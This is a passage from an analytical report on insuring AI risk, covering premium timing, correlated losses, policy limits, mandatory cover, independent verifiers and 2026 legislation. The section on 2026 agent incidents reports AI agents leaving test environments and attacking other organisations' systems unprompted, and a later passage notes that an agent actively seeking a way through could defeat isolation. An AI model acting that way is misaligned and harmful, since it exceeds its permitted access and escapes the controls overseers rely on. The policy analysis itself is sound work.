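Continuous monitoring can reveal a change in risk before anyone makes a claim. A managing director at the cyber underwriting agency Coalition told Dyson that if attackers use advanced scanning to find weaknesses, insurers need to do the same when they choose customers. Under a yearly policy with a fixed price, an insurer that finds a new weakness can warn the customer straight away, but it can't charge more until renewal. Premiums would respond faster if the contract let the price change with each scan, but this would make the customer's costs less predictable, and predictable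 costs are part of why people buy insurance.

Usage-based prices respond quickly to changes in the amount of activity. Weil points to workers' compensation, where the insurer bases the premium on an estimate of the employer's payroll and corrects the premium at the end of the year. An AI insurer could do the same with usage. The company with the customer-service chatbot paid about $92,300 for a million questions a year. If customers asked 1.5 million, it would owe another $46,200. But if a software update doubled the share of harmful answers while usage stayed the same, the company would owe nothing extra until the insurer changed the rate per question.

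Repeated testing can catch that kind of change. If the insurer knows that the old version gave harmful answers 0.3% of the time, a test of 10,000 questions would have less than a 1% chance of missing a doubling of that rate. A computer could ask them all before the new version reached customers. But AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, so if an agent changes at a random moment, the next test is on average six or seven weeks away.

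Weil proposes repricing developers' insurance mid-policy. The insurer would underwrite the developer again after any of three events: a new frontier training run, a move from controlled access to open weights, or the appearance of capabilities beyond those the insurer had evaluated. Open weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, published so that anyone can run it. Ordinary updates within the evaluated range would stay under the existing policy.

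Changing the premium mid-policy avoids most of the delay, because the insurer reacts to what the developer does rather than to later claims. If a developer's yearly premium rises from $1 million to $3 million four months into the policy, the developer pays about $1.3 million more over the remaining eight months. If the premium could change only at renewal, the developer would pay nothing extra that year and would have a reason to schedule its riskiest projects just after renewal.

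Timing matters most for open weights. Once a developer has published them, it can't take them back, so a higher premium afterwards costs the developer money without reducing the danger. The insurer would have to quote the new price before the release, so the developer would have to disclose its plans early. Someone also has to define what triggers a new price. If the trigger is a "new frontier training run", defined as any run above a set amount of computing power, a developer could stay just below that amount or divide the work into several smaller runs.

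Weil says this kind of re-underwriting is already routine in commercial insurance. The events he lists are more obvious than most changes in risk, but insurers would still need a way to estimate how much more to charge for a reckless training run than for a careful one.

### What insurers did after the agent incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, leading AI developers disclosed that their agents had left test environments and attacked or probed other organisations' systems without anyone telling them to. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, published on 27 August, says the incidents disclosed by then had caused no reported damage. Insurers had a warning but few claims to analyse.

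Insurers started with the wording of their policies. Executives and analysts told Reuters that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing cyber policies, and that the industry was considering whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker. Most insurers were clarifying that existing cover applied rather than adding exclusions. In September, Beazley confirmed that its cyber policies expressly cover losses involving AI, according to Beinsure's *Beazley confirms AI-affirmative cyber insurance coverage* (2026). Some insurers were discussing exclusions for the failure of a single AI model that affects many customers at once.

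Prices barely moved. Worldwide cyber rates were 4% lower in the third quarter than a year earlier, and American rates were flat after a run of declines. The incidents may not have ended the American decline, because rates there had already been close to flat in the first quarter and only 2% down in the second. Hemenway reports that underwriters were looking more closely at cyber risks linked to AI.

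Even a steep rise in cyber insurance prices would have mostly affected the wrong companies. Cyber insurance mainly protects the organisations that attackers break into, while the developer of a rogue agent would claim on its liability policies. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by Stewarts, a law firm that represents policyholders, says a developer's own cyber policy will not automatically cover attacks its agent makes on others. To discourage developers from running risky tests, insurers would have to raise the price of developers' liability cover, which Marsh's cyber index does not measure.

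In October, Marsh tried to stop insurers from responding to AI risk with exclusions. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reports that the head of Marsh's brokerage business wrote to leading insurers calling AI exclusions a "backward step". He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh acts for buyers, so its position is not surprising. Saini's *Les exclusions générales relatives à l'IA dans les polices d'assurance* reports that Marsh's chief executive also pointed out that there had been very few AI claims so far.

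Later in the year, the reported spread of exclusions differed by type of policy. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, which is mostly about general liability policies, calls the industry's response "remarkably swift". Stewarts, writing about cyber policies, says that exclusions of the kind that would have left Hugging Face without cover were not yet common. Hinton's (2026) *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* reports Erin Kenneally's claim that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it. Kenneally's company wants to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk.

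Cyber insurers can also reduce what they would pay for AI claims without excluding AI or changing the premium. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. If the premium stays the same, the customer pays more per dollar of AI cover, but a price index may not show the increase.

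A bigger test of how quickly premiums respond began in the autumn. Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. Marsh attributes a significant number of them to attackers using AI. By the end of November, companies that help hacking victims were turning some away, as Satter (2026) reports in *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*.

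The increase is too large to be chance if the incidents were independent, but attackers can use one software flaw to get into many companies at once. It is also hard to tell from two fortnights how many of the incidents will lead to insurance payments. CNA cites a forecast that total worldwide cyber premiums will grow by 10% in 2027, but that total can grow because more companies buy cover, even if each policy gets cheaper.

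### Refusal and new conditions

An insurer can refuse to cover a risk without knowing what premium to charge for it. During the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, insurers withdrew war-risk liability cover for ships in the Strait of Hormuz on 5 March, according to CSIS. In May, Willis expected political risk rates in Gulf countries to rise by as much as 20–30% (*Geopolitical instability and digital infrastructure are reshaping global insurance markets*, 2026). Insurers could react quickly because the war was plain to see and they didn't have to count claims first.

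Insurers usually can't withdraw AI cover as quickly as marine war cover. Marine war policies commonly let the insurer cancel at a few days' notice, but American states generally restrict cancellation of ordinary business policies during the year. Like a new price, an AI exclusion in such a policy often needs a regulator's approval and takes effect at renewal. An exclusion is still quicker to prepare than a new price, because the insurer doesn't have to collect claims and calculate a rate. An insurer can refuse new customers sooner, because it has no contract with them yet.

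An insurer can add a new condition almost as quickly as a blanket exclusion, and the condition can distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, written by lawyers after the Hugging Face incident, suggests that insurers ask whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops an agent from reaching data outside its task. If an insurer made the lender's human check a condition of renewal, the check would be in place from the first day of the new policy.

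Policy conditions can backfire if they penalize honesty. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes use an internal staff report of a safety problem to deny cover to the company's directors. That would give directors a strong reason to fix safety problems, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting them.

Competition limits insurers' ability to refuse cover or impose conditions, as well as the prices they can charge. In 2021, when cover was scarce, a company that disliked its insurer's security requirements had few alternatives. In a soft market, it can switch to a less demanding insurer, and its broker may advise it to do so.

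## Which AI losses are too large or too correlated for private insurers?

Insurers charge only for the losses they expect to pay, however quickly they can change their prices, so premiums leave out much of the harm from the largest AI failures. Policies limit how much the insurer pays, and if one fault affects thousands of customers in the same week, the insurer can go bankrupt before it has paid them all.

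### What a policy limit leaves out

Suppose an AI developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the developer's policy has a limit of $50 million, the insurer expects to pay only 0.1% × $50 million, or $50,000 a year. With a loading of 35% of the premium, the risk of this disaster adds about $76,900 to the annual premium.

Now suppose a safeguard that costs $5 million a year would halve the chance of the disaster. It would prevent $50 million of expected damage a year, ten times its cost. How much the developer saves on insurance depends on the limit:

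| Policy limit | Insurer's expected payout for the disaster | Premium saved by halving the chance |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $50,000 | $38,500 |
| $300 million | $300,000 | $230,800 |
| $6.5 billion | $6.5 million | $5 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $76.9 million |

The premium discount covers the cost of the safeguard only if the policy limit is at least $6.5 billion, which is 130 times the highest limit on today's specialist AI policies.

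The developer may still buy the safeguard to protect its own assets. If it owns $20 billion that a court could take, halving the chance saves it about $10 million a year in expected damages. If it owns only $1 billion, the saving is about $500,000, and the safeguard is not worth buying. A policy with a low limit does little to change either decision.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that a developer's solvency already caps its liability. He would set a legal cap well above that level and require developers to insure up to it. But he doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them scale back their work. He gives the $200 billion figure as an example, without a calculation. Some people would welcome that reduction, because the work could do so much damage.

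### Why more customers may not help

Insurers manage risk by pooling it across many customers. Although any one customer's loss is unpredictable, the average loss across thousands of customers is fairly steady if the losses are independent.

Let σ be the standard deviation of one customer's yearly loss, n the number of customers, and ρ the correlation between any two customers' losses. The variance of the total loss is nσ² for the customers taken one at a time, plus n(n − 1)ρσ² for the tendency of their losses to move together. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss:

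σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As the number of customers, n, grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks towards zero, but ρ stays the same. With 10,000 customers and independent losses, the standard deviation of the average loss is 0.01σ. If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 0.10σ, ten times as large, and raising the number of customers to a million would reduce it by less than 1%.

Even a correlation of 0.01 between customers' claims can leave an insurer owing several years' premiums at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers, and each has on average a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. In a normal year, about 90 of them claim. About once a century, a fault in the AI model they all use causes another 1,000 claims. This pattern produces a correlation of 0.01 between any two customers' claims. The insurer collects about $154 million a year in premiums, but in the year of the fault it owes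 $1.09 billion, or about seven years' premiums.

The insurer has to hold capital for that year. If each dollar of capital costs 6 cents a year, as in the mammography example, the extra $990 million costs about $5,900 per policy, which is more than the entire loading of about $5,400. An insurer that expects such a fault therefore has to charge more or exclude it. If the claims were independent, preparing for a one-in-100 bad year would cost about $140 per policy.

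The worst losses would be smaller if customers used different models. If the 10,000 customers were split evenly among four models, each with its own one-in-100 chance of a fault, faults would occur four times as often, but each would add only 250 claims. The worst year in a century would cost about $340 million instead of $1.09 billion. An insurer could encourage this by charging less to customers whose model few others use. The benefit would be smaller if the models shared a weakness, such as relying on the same cloud provider, or could all be fooled by the same trick.

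Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to the newsletter article *The coverage gap*. CSIS reports that he said they couldn't afford one AI provider's mistake causing 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

### How contracts spread the loss

Developers' contracts usually limit how much they pay when a faulty model causes damage, so a fault leads to more separate insurance claims than it would if the developer paid for all the damage. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that other developers' terms are similar. The main exception is intellectual property, where several developers promise to cover customers against infringement claims.

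Suppose a hiring company pays $100,000 a year for a model, and a fault makes the model reject applicants unfairly. If the company has to pay $2 million in damages, it can recover at most $100,000 from the developer. Its own insurer pays most of the rest, if the policy covers it. The same thing happens at every other company that uses the model, so insurers receive thousands of claims under many kinds of policy.

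This also sends the price signal to the wrong company, because the hiring company's premium goes up but only the developer can correct the model. The hiring company can add checks or switch models, though CSIS says that even large firms have little bargaining power because there are so few developers. If insurers could recover the full cost from the developer, it would have a much stronger reason to prevent the fault, but it might be unable to pay.

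### When the insurer would fail too

A policy limit protects an insurer from one expensive customer, but not from thousands of customers claiming at once. An insurer with 10,000 policies of $1 million each could owe $10 billion. Suppose it has $1.2 billion in capital, enough to cover a once-a-century fault. A worse fault, with a 0.1% chance of happening each year, would make every customer claim and could leave the insurer unable to pay them all.

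The expected cost of those claims is $10 million a year, or $1,000 per policy. But the insurer's owners can lose only their $1.2 billion, so their expected cost is $1.2 million, or $120 per policy. They have no financial reason to charge for the other $880, which would fall on customers with unpaid claims. A competitor that ignored the worse fault altogether could undercut the insurer. Like a small AI company, an insurer is judgment-proof, but at a higher level.

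Regulators and reinsurers limit this by insisting that insurers hold enough capital. But Trout notes that insurers commonly measure catastrophes by the loss they expect once in 100 or 250 years. A one-in-1,000-year disaster is rarer than either. And no insurer would expect to pay for a disaster that destroyed the courts and the financial system, so no premium would reflect it.

### Cover for the largest developers

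According to CSIS, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. That is six times the highest limit on a specialist AI policy, but only a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which CSIS says Anthropic is paying from its own resources. Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that build frontier models. Aon has no obvious reason to exaggerate the shortage, since it earns money by arranging such cover, although a shortage also makes a good broker more valuable.

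The shortage of cover is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are. Much of the demand for cover comes from lawsuits that developers already face over copyright and harm to individual users. A developer can be hard to insure because a large claim is likely, even if a catastrophe is unlikely.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firms they insure. Microsoft, Meta and Google already use them for some of their cyber and online-platform risks. A captive can give a company a formal way to save for its losses and can buy reinsurance for some of them. But if the captive keeps the risk, the company is paying premiums to itself. If OpenAI's captive charged it $10 million too little, OpenAI would gain $10 million as the customer and lose $10 million as the owner. The premium would be a useful signal only if the company's managers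 wanted an honest estimate, or if an outside reinsurer took enough of the risk to insist on one.

### Berliner's nine tests

Insurers have a standard checklist for deciding whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published it in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied it to generative AI in a report for the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers:

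| Test | What makes a risk insurable | Problem with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses occur by chance and are predictable on average | Failures may be systematic |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can bear the worst case | **Fails:** bad code could disrupt many businesses at once |
| Average loss | The typical loss is moderate | **Fails:** misinformation and fines can be very costly |
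| Loss frequency | Losses occur often enough to estimate a rate | Little data now, though this should improve |
| Information | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | **Fails:** insurers struggle to check AI systems and safeguards |
| Premium | It covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | Uncertainty may make cover too expensive for small firms |
| Limits | They are high enough for customers | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
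| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Cover for harmful or biased content may be unacceptable |
| Law | Cover is legal | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

CSIS describes this assessment inconsistently. In one place it lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the three failures. In another it lists the same three failures as the table, along with five partial problems and one pass. The research summary by Jia and colleagues confirms that the worst three are maximum possible loss, average loss and information.

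The Geneva Association (2025) calls the ratings subjective and open to debate. The three failures are not equally serious. A high average loss makes cover expensive, but insurers can cope if losses are independent and they have enough data. They can also set a low limit on payouts. Testing and access to a customer's logs can give insurers some of the information they lack. An event that costs more than all insurers together can pay is a much harder problem, because better data would not make the loss smaller.

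The information failure appears in the association's survey of 600 people involved in buying business insurance. Those whose companies used generative AI most often, or had suffered severe failures, wanted cover most. This is consistent with adverse selection, though frequent users would want more cover even if their systems were safe.

The assessment also gives one verdict for a very broad range of risks. A shop's chatbot and a developer's most capable model both involve generative AI, but only the developer's model could plausibly cause a disaster that bankrupts an insurer. Jia and colleagues find older kinds of AI, which classify or predict within a narrow task, fairly insurable. They expect insurers to cover more generative AI risks as they learn about them, and urge insurers to start with small trial products instead of waiting for perfect data.

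### The case for optimism

In a spring 2026 essay, Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They want courts and insurers to consider each kind of AI liability separately. If a robot injures a worker, for example, the claim is much like any other bodily injury claim, and an insurer can cover it without knowing how to price copyright lawsuits.

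Separating AI losses into categories is a good answer to the claim that AI as a whole is uninsurable. Most businesses need cover for ordinary losses, which can remain insurable even if another category is not. But losses in different categories can still be correlated. One faulty model could injure patients, reject job applicants and leak private data in the same month, and the insurer would have to pay under three kinds of policy.

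Sharkey and Abraham's main precedent is the growth of cyber insurance, which has been profitable partly because insurers use exclusions and low limits for catastrophes. Two 2023 estimates that Trout cites suggest how much those terms leave uninsured. One puts insured losses from a one-in-250-year cyber catastrophe in the United States at $30 billion, and the other puts the economic loss from a major cyberattack scenario at $1.1 trillion over five years. The estimates describe different events, so the comparison is inexact, but a cyber insurance market can clearly thrive while very large losses remain uninsured.

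Trout concludes that insurers price catastrophic risks reasonably well when they know about them but are unsure of their size, and fail badly when they have not thought of them. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through Covid-19 fairly well, but insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout also blames the pandemic for much of the surge in cyber claims, because staff suddenly working from home were easier to attack. If he is right, cyber insurers missed a correlation between cyberattacks and an event that seemed to have nothing to do with computers.

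Terrorism is a starker example. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered it in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Free cover had given building owners no reason to prepare for an attack, and the later price was high partly because insurers' capital was depleted.

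By Trout's account, insurers may be able to estimate the risk of a fault in a popular AI model because they have at least thought of it. He would have less reason to expect them to estimate the risk of a failure that nobody has imagined.

### Did nuclear insurers know better than the government?

The best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The government-commissioned Rasmussen Report of 1975 had estimated once in 20,000. Trout cites a 1992 study of historical accidents as showing that the insurers were more accurate.

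Trout treats these as estimates of the same event, damage to a reactor's core, but they may not be. The Rasmussen figure is for a core melt, and a core can be damaged without melting. A figure inferred from premiums covers whatever accidents the insurer would have to pay for. The 1981 study was about a fund for decommissioning reactors, so any accident that closed a plant for good might be relevant, whether or not the core melted. If the insurance covered more than meltdowns, insurers would have estimated a higher frequency even if they agreed with the government about the likelihood of a meltdown.

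The timing also helped the insurers. The Rasmussen Report came out four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the study of premiums came out two years after it. American reactors had by then operated for several hundred reactor-years, so anyone who counted that one accident would have reached an estimate close to one in 400. If insurers had raised their premiums after the accident, their estimate partly reflected hindsight.

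A premium includes loading as well as expected loss. If the researchers treated the whole premium as expected loss and 35% of it was loading, the insurers' estimate was closer to one in 615. Insurers also charge extra for uncertainty, so a high premium may reflect caution rather than knowledge of how often accidents would occur.

The official estimate still looks far too low. The insurers' estimate of one in 400 is closer, measured as a ratio, if the true frequency is above about one in 2,800. If the true frequency were one in 2,000, the insurers' estimate would have been five times too high and the government's ten times too low. Overestimating a risk is also usually less dangerous for public safety than underestimating it.

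But the insurers were estimating how often accidents happen, and their policy limits spared them the full cost. Adjusted for inflation, the American nuclear insurers' pool has hardly raised its maximum cover since 1957. Within that limit, its prices seem to reflect safety. Its engineers inspect each site and can add a surcharge to the premium. Their ratings correlate with the nuclear regulator's reports and the industry's own safety index. An AI insurer could try to copy the inspections, but it would be judging a much less familiar technology.

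### Do ordinary safeguards also prevent catastrophes?

If limits keep catastrophes out of the premium, insurance might still help indirectly. An insurer rewards the developer for avoiding ordinary claims, and some of the same safeguards may make a catastrophe less likely. Weil has made this argument about security and monitoring. There is no record of AI catastrophes to test it on, but it is possible to look at what each safeguard does:

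| Safeguard | Ordinary loss it could reduce | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the copyright of training data | Infringement claims | Almost none |
| Filtering out invented answers | Claims from misled customers | Small in most uses |
| Protecting the model from thieves | Theft of data and trade secrets | Could keep a dangerous model from criminals |
| Isolating agents during tests | Claims from organisations they break into | Could contain a more dangerous agent |

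The overlap between preventing small accidents and preventing catastrophes is greatest where both start in the same way. An insurer that had to pay for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face would want developers to isolate their test agents properly, and that isolation would matter even more with a more capable agent. But the insurer would only want enough isolation to prevent the claims it covers. A barrier that stops 99% of today's agents may keep claims down, but it might not hold an agent that was actively looking for a way through.

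Copyright has produced the largest settlement so far, but the precautions that reduce copyright claims have almost no overlap with those that reduce the risk of catastrophe. If a discount leads a developer to move ten engineers from testing for dangerous abilities to checking training data, its premium falls, but the risk of catastrophe may rise.

A good record on small accidents can be misleading about the risk of large ones. In 2005, an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker later found that BP had taken a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was also controlling the danger of explosions and leaks. Safety measures such as gloves and handrails prevent many injuries but don't make a refinery less likely to explode.

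A safeguard that reduces ordinary claims can make the worst year more expensive. Suppose one of the four models used by the insurer's 10,000 customers now makes half as many everyday errors as the others, so the insurer offers a discount for using it and every customer switches. Ordinary claims fall from 90 a year to 45, and the expected loss falls by almost half. But if the model still has a one-in-100 chance of a shared fault, that fault would add 1,000 claims instead of 250, raising the cost of the worst year in a century from $340 million to about $1.05 billion.

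## Should AI developers be required to carry liability insurance?

A developer that could not pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. A developer with $2 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm to outsiders creates an expected harm of $100 million a year. But it can lose only its $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $20 million a year. With a loading of 35% of the premium, cover for the full $10 billion would cost about $153.8 million a year. Few companies would pay that much to avoid an expected loss of $20 million, especially when most of the money would protect other people.

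If a law required the developer to buy the insurance, a safeguard that halved the chance of the disaster would save the developer $76.9 million a year in premiums. Without insurance, the same safeguard would reduce the developer's expected losses by only $10 million a year.

Trout gives two more reasons to make insurance mandatory. A developer that voluntarily buys expensive cover takes on a cost that its competitors avoid, while a mandate imposes the cost on all of them. A mandate also means that insurers needn't fear losing customers by making them safer, because those customers can't drop their cover.

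### Weil's proposal

In his July 2026 essay, Weil proposes that insurers check the safety of frontier AI developers. His scheme has six parts:

1. The government sets the minimum liability cover that developers must carry in different circumstances, and checks that their insurers are solvent and follow ordinary rules of conduct.
2. The insurer assesses the developer, using its own specialists or an outside firm that it hires. It bases the premium on things it can observe before any loss, such as the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer deploys the model.
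3. Where the insurer can't tell how dangerous a system is, it charges more. A developer can therefore lower its premium by showing the insurer how the system works.
4. The insurer keeps monitoring the developer and can make continued cover depend on fixing safety problems. The developer still bears part of any loss.
5. The insurer discloses its risk assessments and is liable if they are false.
6. Public officials oversee the extreme risks that the premium leaves out.

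An insurer loses money on claims if it sets the premium too low and loses the customer if it sets the premium too high. Weil does not say how much coverage the law should require.

Weil argues that the government could do its part without expert judgment about which models are safe, which seems optimistic. To choose a sensible minimum for coverage, officials need some idea of how much harm a model could do. To know whether an insurer is solvent, they need to know whether it has underestimated the risk of its largest policies. Weil also leaves extreme risks to the government, and those probably require the most expertise. Officials would still need less knowledge than a regulator that approved every model.

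An insurer that underprices rare losses can also take years to lose money. If it covers a disaster with a 1% yearly chance, it is about 90% likely to go ten years without a claim. It could charge half the right price for that decade and report a profit every year. The disclosure rule is important because it would let outsiders challenge a poor assessment before the disaster.

### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

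Weil offers his plan as an alternative to independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the IVO model, the state decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve it. Supporters think these verifiers would understand the technology better than a government agency and could update their standards faster. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the model, also sponsored the CSIS study that recommends it.

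Weil mainly objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifier. He compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities could shop for the agency most likely to give a good rating, which pressured agencies to be lenient. Competition between verifiers, which is supposed to make them better, could make them less strict in the same way.

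A developer can benefit from shopping around for a verifier even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster, and each of five verifiers is equally likely to estimate the chance at 0.5% or 1.5%. There is a 97% chance that at least one estimates 0.5%, and the developer can hire that one.

Developers can shop for insurers in the same way, and the cheapest insurer is often the one that has underestimated the risk, but it loses money by that mistake. On a policy with a $1 billion limit, an insurer that believed the lower figure would charge about $7.7 million a year for an expected payout of $10 million. Insurers that have learned this raise their prices to allow for it.

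To reduce the conflict of interest, supporters of IVOs have proposed that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that was too lenient. Weil replies that officials would need the expertise to second-guess the verifier's technical judgments, and that a government with such expertise would have less need for private verifiers. Some laws and bills also prohibit a developer from making an auditor's fee depend on the result. That stops a developer from paying for a pass, but an auditor with a fixed fee still wants to be hired again next year. If the state assigned verifiers, developers couldn't shop for a lenient one, but a verifier that made a mistake still wouldn't have to pay for the harm.

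The two models could also be combined. Weil would let an insurer hire an independent evaluator, and CSIS wants verifiers partly to give insurers a basis for setting prices. Weil cares most that the evaluator answers to a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong.

### What legislators have done so far

Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme on 2 June 2026. According to CSIS, the state can license up to five IVOs from July 2027. Developers don't have to use them, but passing a check counts as evidence in their favour in a civil lawsuit. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires the University of Connecticut to report on the pilot by 31 January 2029. That is only 19 months after licensing can begin, so the university may be able to report how many companies took part but is unlikely to learn whether serious accidents became rarer.

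California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September, as the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) confirms. Weil had written in July that the bill had failed. The enacted version contains no safe harbour from liability, though CSIS describes the bill as offering one to certified developers. Under the law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

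Under the enacted law, a developer that passes an audit can still lose in court, so it still has reason to take other precautions. This weakens one of Weil's objections, that a liability shield would encourage developers to do only what earned the shield.

California's scheme is voluntary, and the state has until 2028 to set the criteria for verifiers. A company can pay the verifier that assesses it, but the payment cannot depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. A January analysis by the California Senate Rules Committee lists Fathom as the official source of SB 813, and CSIS says Connecticut's scheme is based directly on Fathom's framework.

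Illinois's new 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents could give insurers useful data, but it doesn't make a developer's assets any larger.

The federal FRONTIER Act would go further than the state schemes by making verification compulsory for the biggest developers. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Under the bill, a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed IVO, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in such spending would need a yearly audit. For these audits, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each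 other and bars fees that depend on the result. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were still independent of the industry.

An IVO would have to judge whether a developer's precautions were enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An insurer has a simpler task, because it can quote a price for the risk and let the developer decide whether the model is worth it. But that price reflects only the harm the insurer would pay for, while an IVO is supposed to consider all the harm.

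Weil thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to include an insurance requirement. The bill would stop states from imposing new rules on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing, verification or incident reporting. The sponsors' summary of that clause doesn't mention insurance, so a state might still be able to require it. But a developer could argue in court that an insurer's compulsory inspections were a form of auditing.

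### Two mandates with very different effects

Whether a mandate does any good depends heavily on its terms. Trout compares one that he expects to achieve little with one that he prefers:

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and deployers | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Specified catastrophic risks |
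| Required limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for the specified risks, such as failures of critical infrastructure |
| Captives | Allowed | Banned |
| Insurer's financial strength | No minimum rating | High rating required |

Trout expects that under the broad mandate, several insurers would compete for customers, do only modest research and wait to learn from claims whether their prices were right. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. The largest AI companies would use their captives (insurers they own), so they would mostly pay premiums to themselves.

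Trout's preference for the narrow mandate is not obviously self-serving. His employer, AIUC, sells policies for AI agents with fairly modest limits, so a broad mandate would probably bring it more customers. But AIUC might hope to advise or run the specialised insurer that the narrow mandate would create.

His criticism of the broad mandate is convincing for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, who can leave, but less so for small firms that harm outsiders. Michigan's gas stations had to carry only $1 million of cover per leak, and leaks apparently became rarer once private insurers priced that cover by risk. A similar rule might work for small vendors whose agents can alter other companies' data. But it would need premiums or conditions that reward precautions, because compulsory car insurance seems to have increased road deaths.

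Even a $2 billion limit leaves most of the damage from the largest disasters uninsured. In the previous section's example, a $5 million safeguard against a $100 billion disaster would cut the premium by only about $1.5 million under this limit. The narrow mandate works much better when the damage is close to the limit. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $2 billion of damage, halving that chance saves about $15.4 million in premiums.

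### Who would sell a $2 billion policy?

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover, for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit. Cyber insurance premiums are usually 0.05–0.5% of the limit. Much of the higher premium probably covers insurers' uncertainty about the risk rather than expected losses. If loading were only 35% of the premium, a rate of 6–10% would imply that the insurer expected to pay the full limit about once every 15 to 26 years.

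Trout expects insurers to stop selling coverage above about $500 million. If he is right, a mandate with a $2 billion limit would amount to a ban on frontier development, an outcome he calls "a pyrrhic victory". People who think frontier development should stop might welcome a ban, but they would do better to argue for it openly. An insurer may refuse coverage because the risk is too high or because it doesn't understand the risk, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

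Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. The nuclear case is less reassuring than he suggests because, according to Trout, nobody would insure nuclear plants in the industry's early days until the government intervened.

Trout would therefore have the government encourage AI developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to set up a joint underwriting association if they refuse. In such an association, insurers share a risk that few of them want to take alone, and the government can force them to join. He prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members, could borrow engineers from them and would have more reason to pay for safety research.

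Unlike a captive with a single owner, a mutual owned by several AI developers gives its members reason to watch each other. Suppose five equal members own the mutual and it charges one of them $10 million too little. That member gains $10 million as a customer and loses $2 million as an owner. The other four lose $2 million each, so they would want their competitor to be charged accurately. They would have less reason to object if the mutual undercharged all five, since the victims of a disaster might bear the shortfall, which is why the rule about financial strength matters.

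The mutual or association would probably have a monopoly, which Trout favours for the sake of safety research. Weil instead relies on competition to stop insurers from overcharging. A mutual returns any overcharge to its members, but an association owned by insurers would need someone to supervise its prices.

### Fault and strict liability

Premiums also depend on what a victim has to prove. Under negligence, or fault-based liability, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, which Trout also calls no-fault liability, it pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

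In principle, a court should find a company negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the harm it would have prevented. In practice, Trout says, courts mostly compare the company with the rest of its industry. Consider a developer that might cause $1 billion of harm. The yearly chance is 2% if its precautions are worse than the industry's usual practice, 1% if they match it and 0.5% if they are better. If courts judged this perfectly, the premiums would be:

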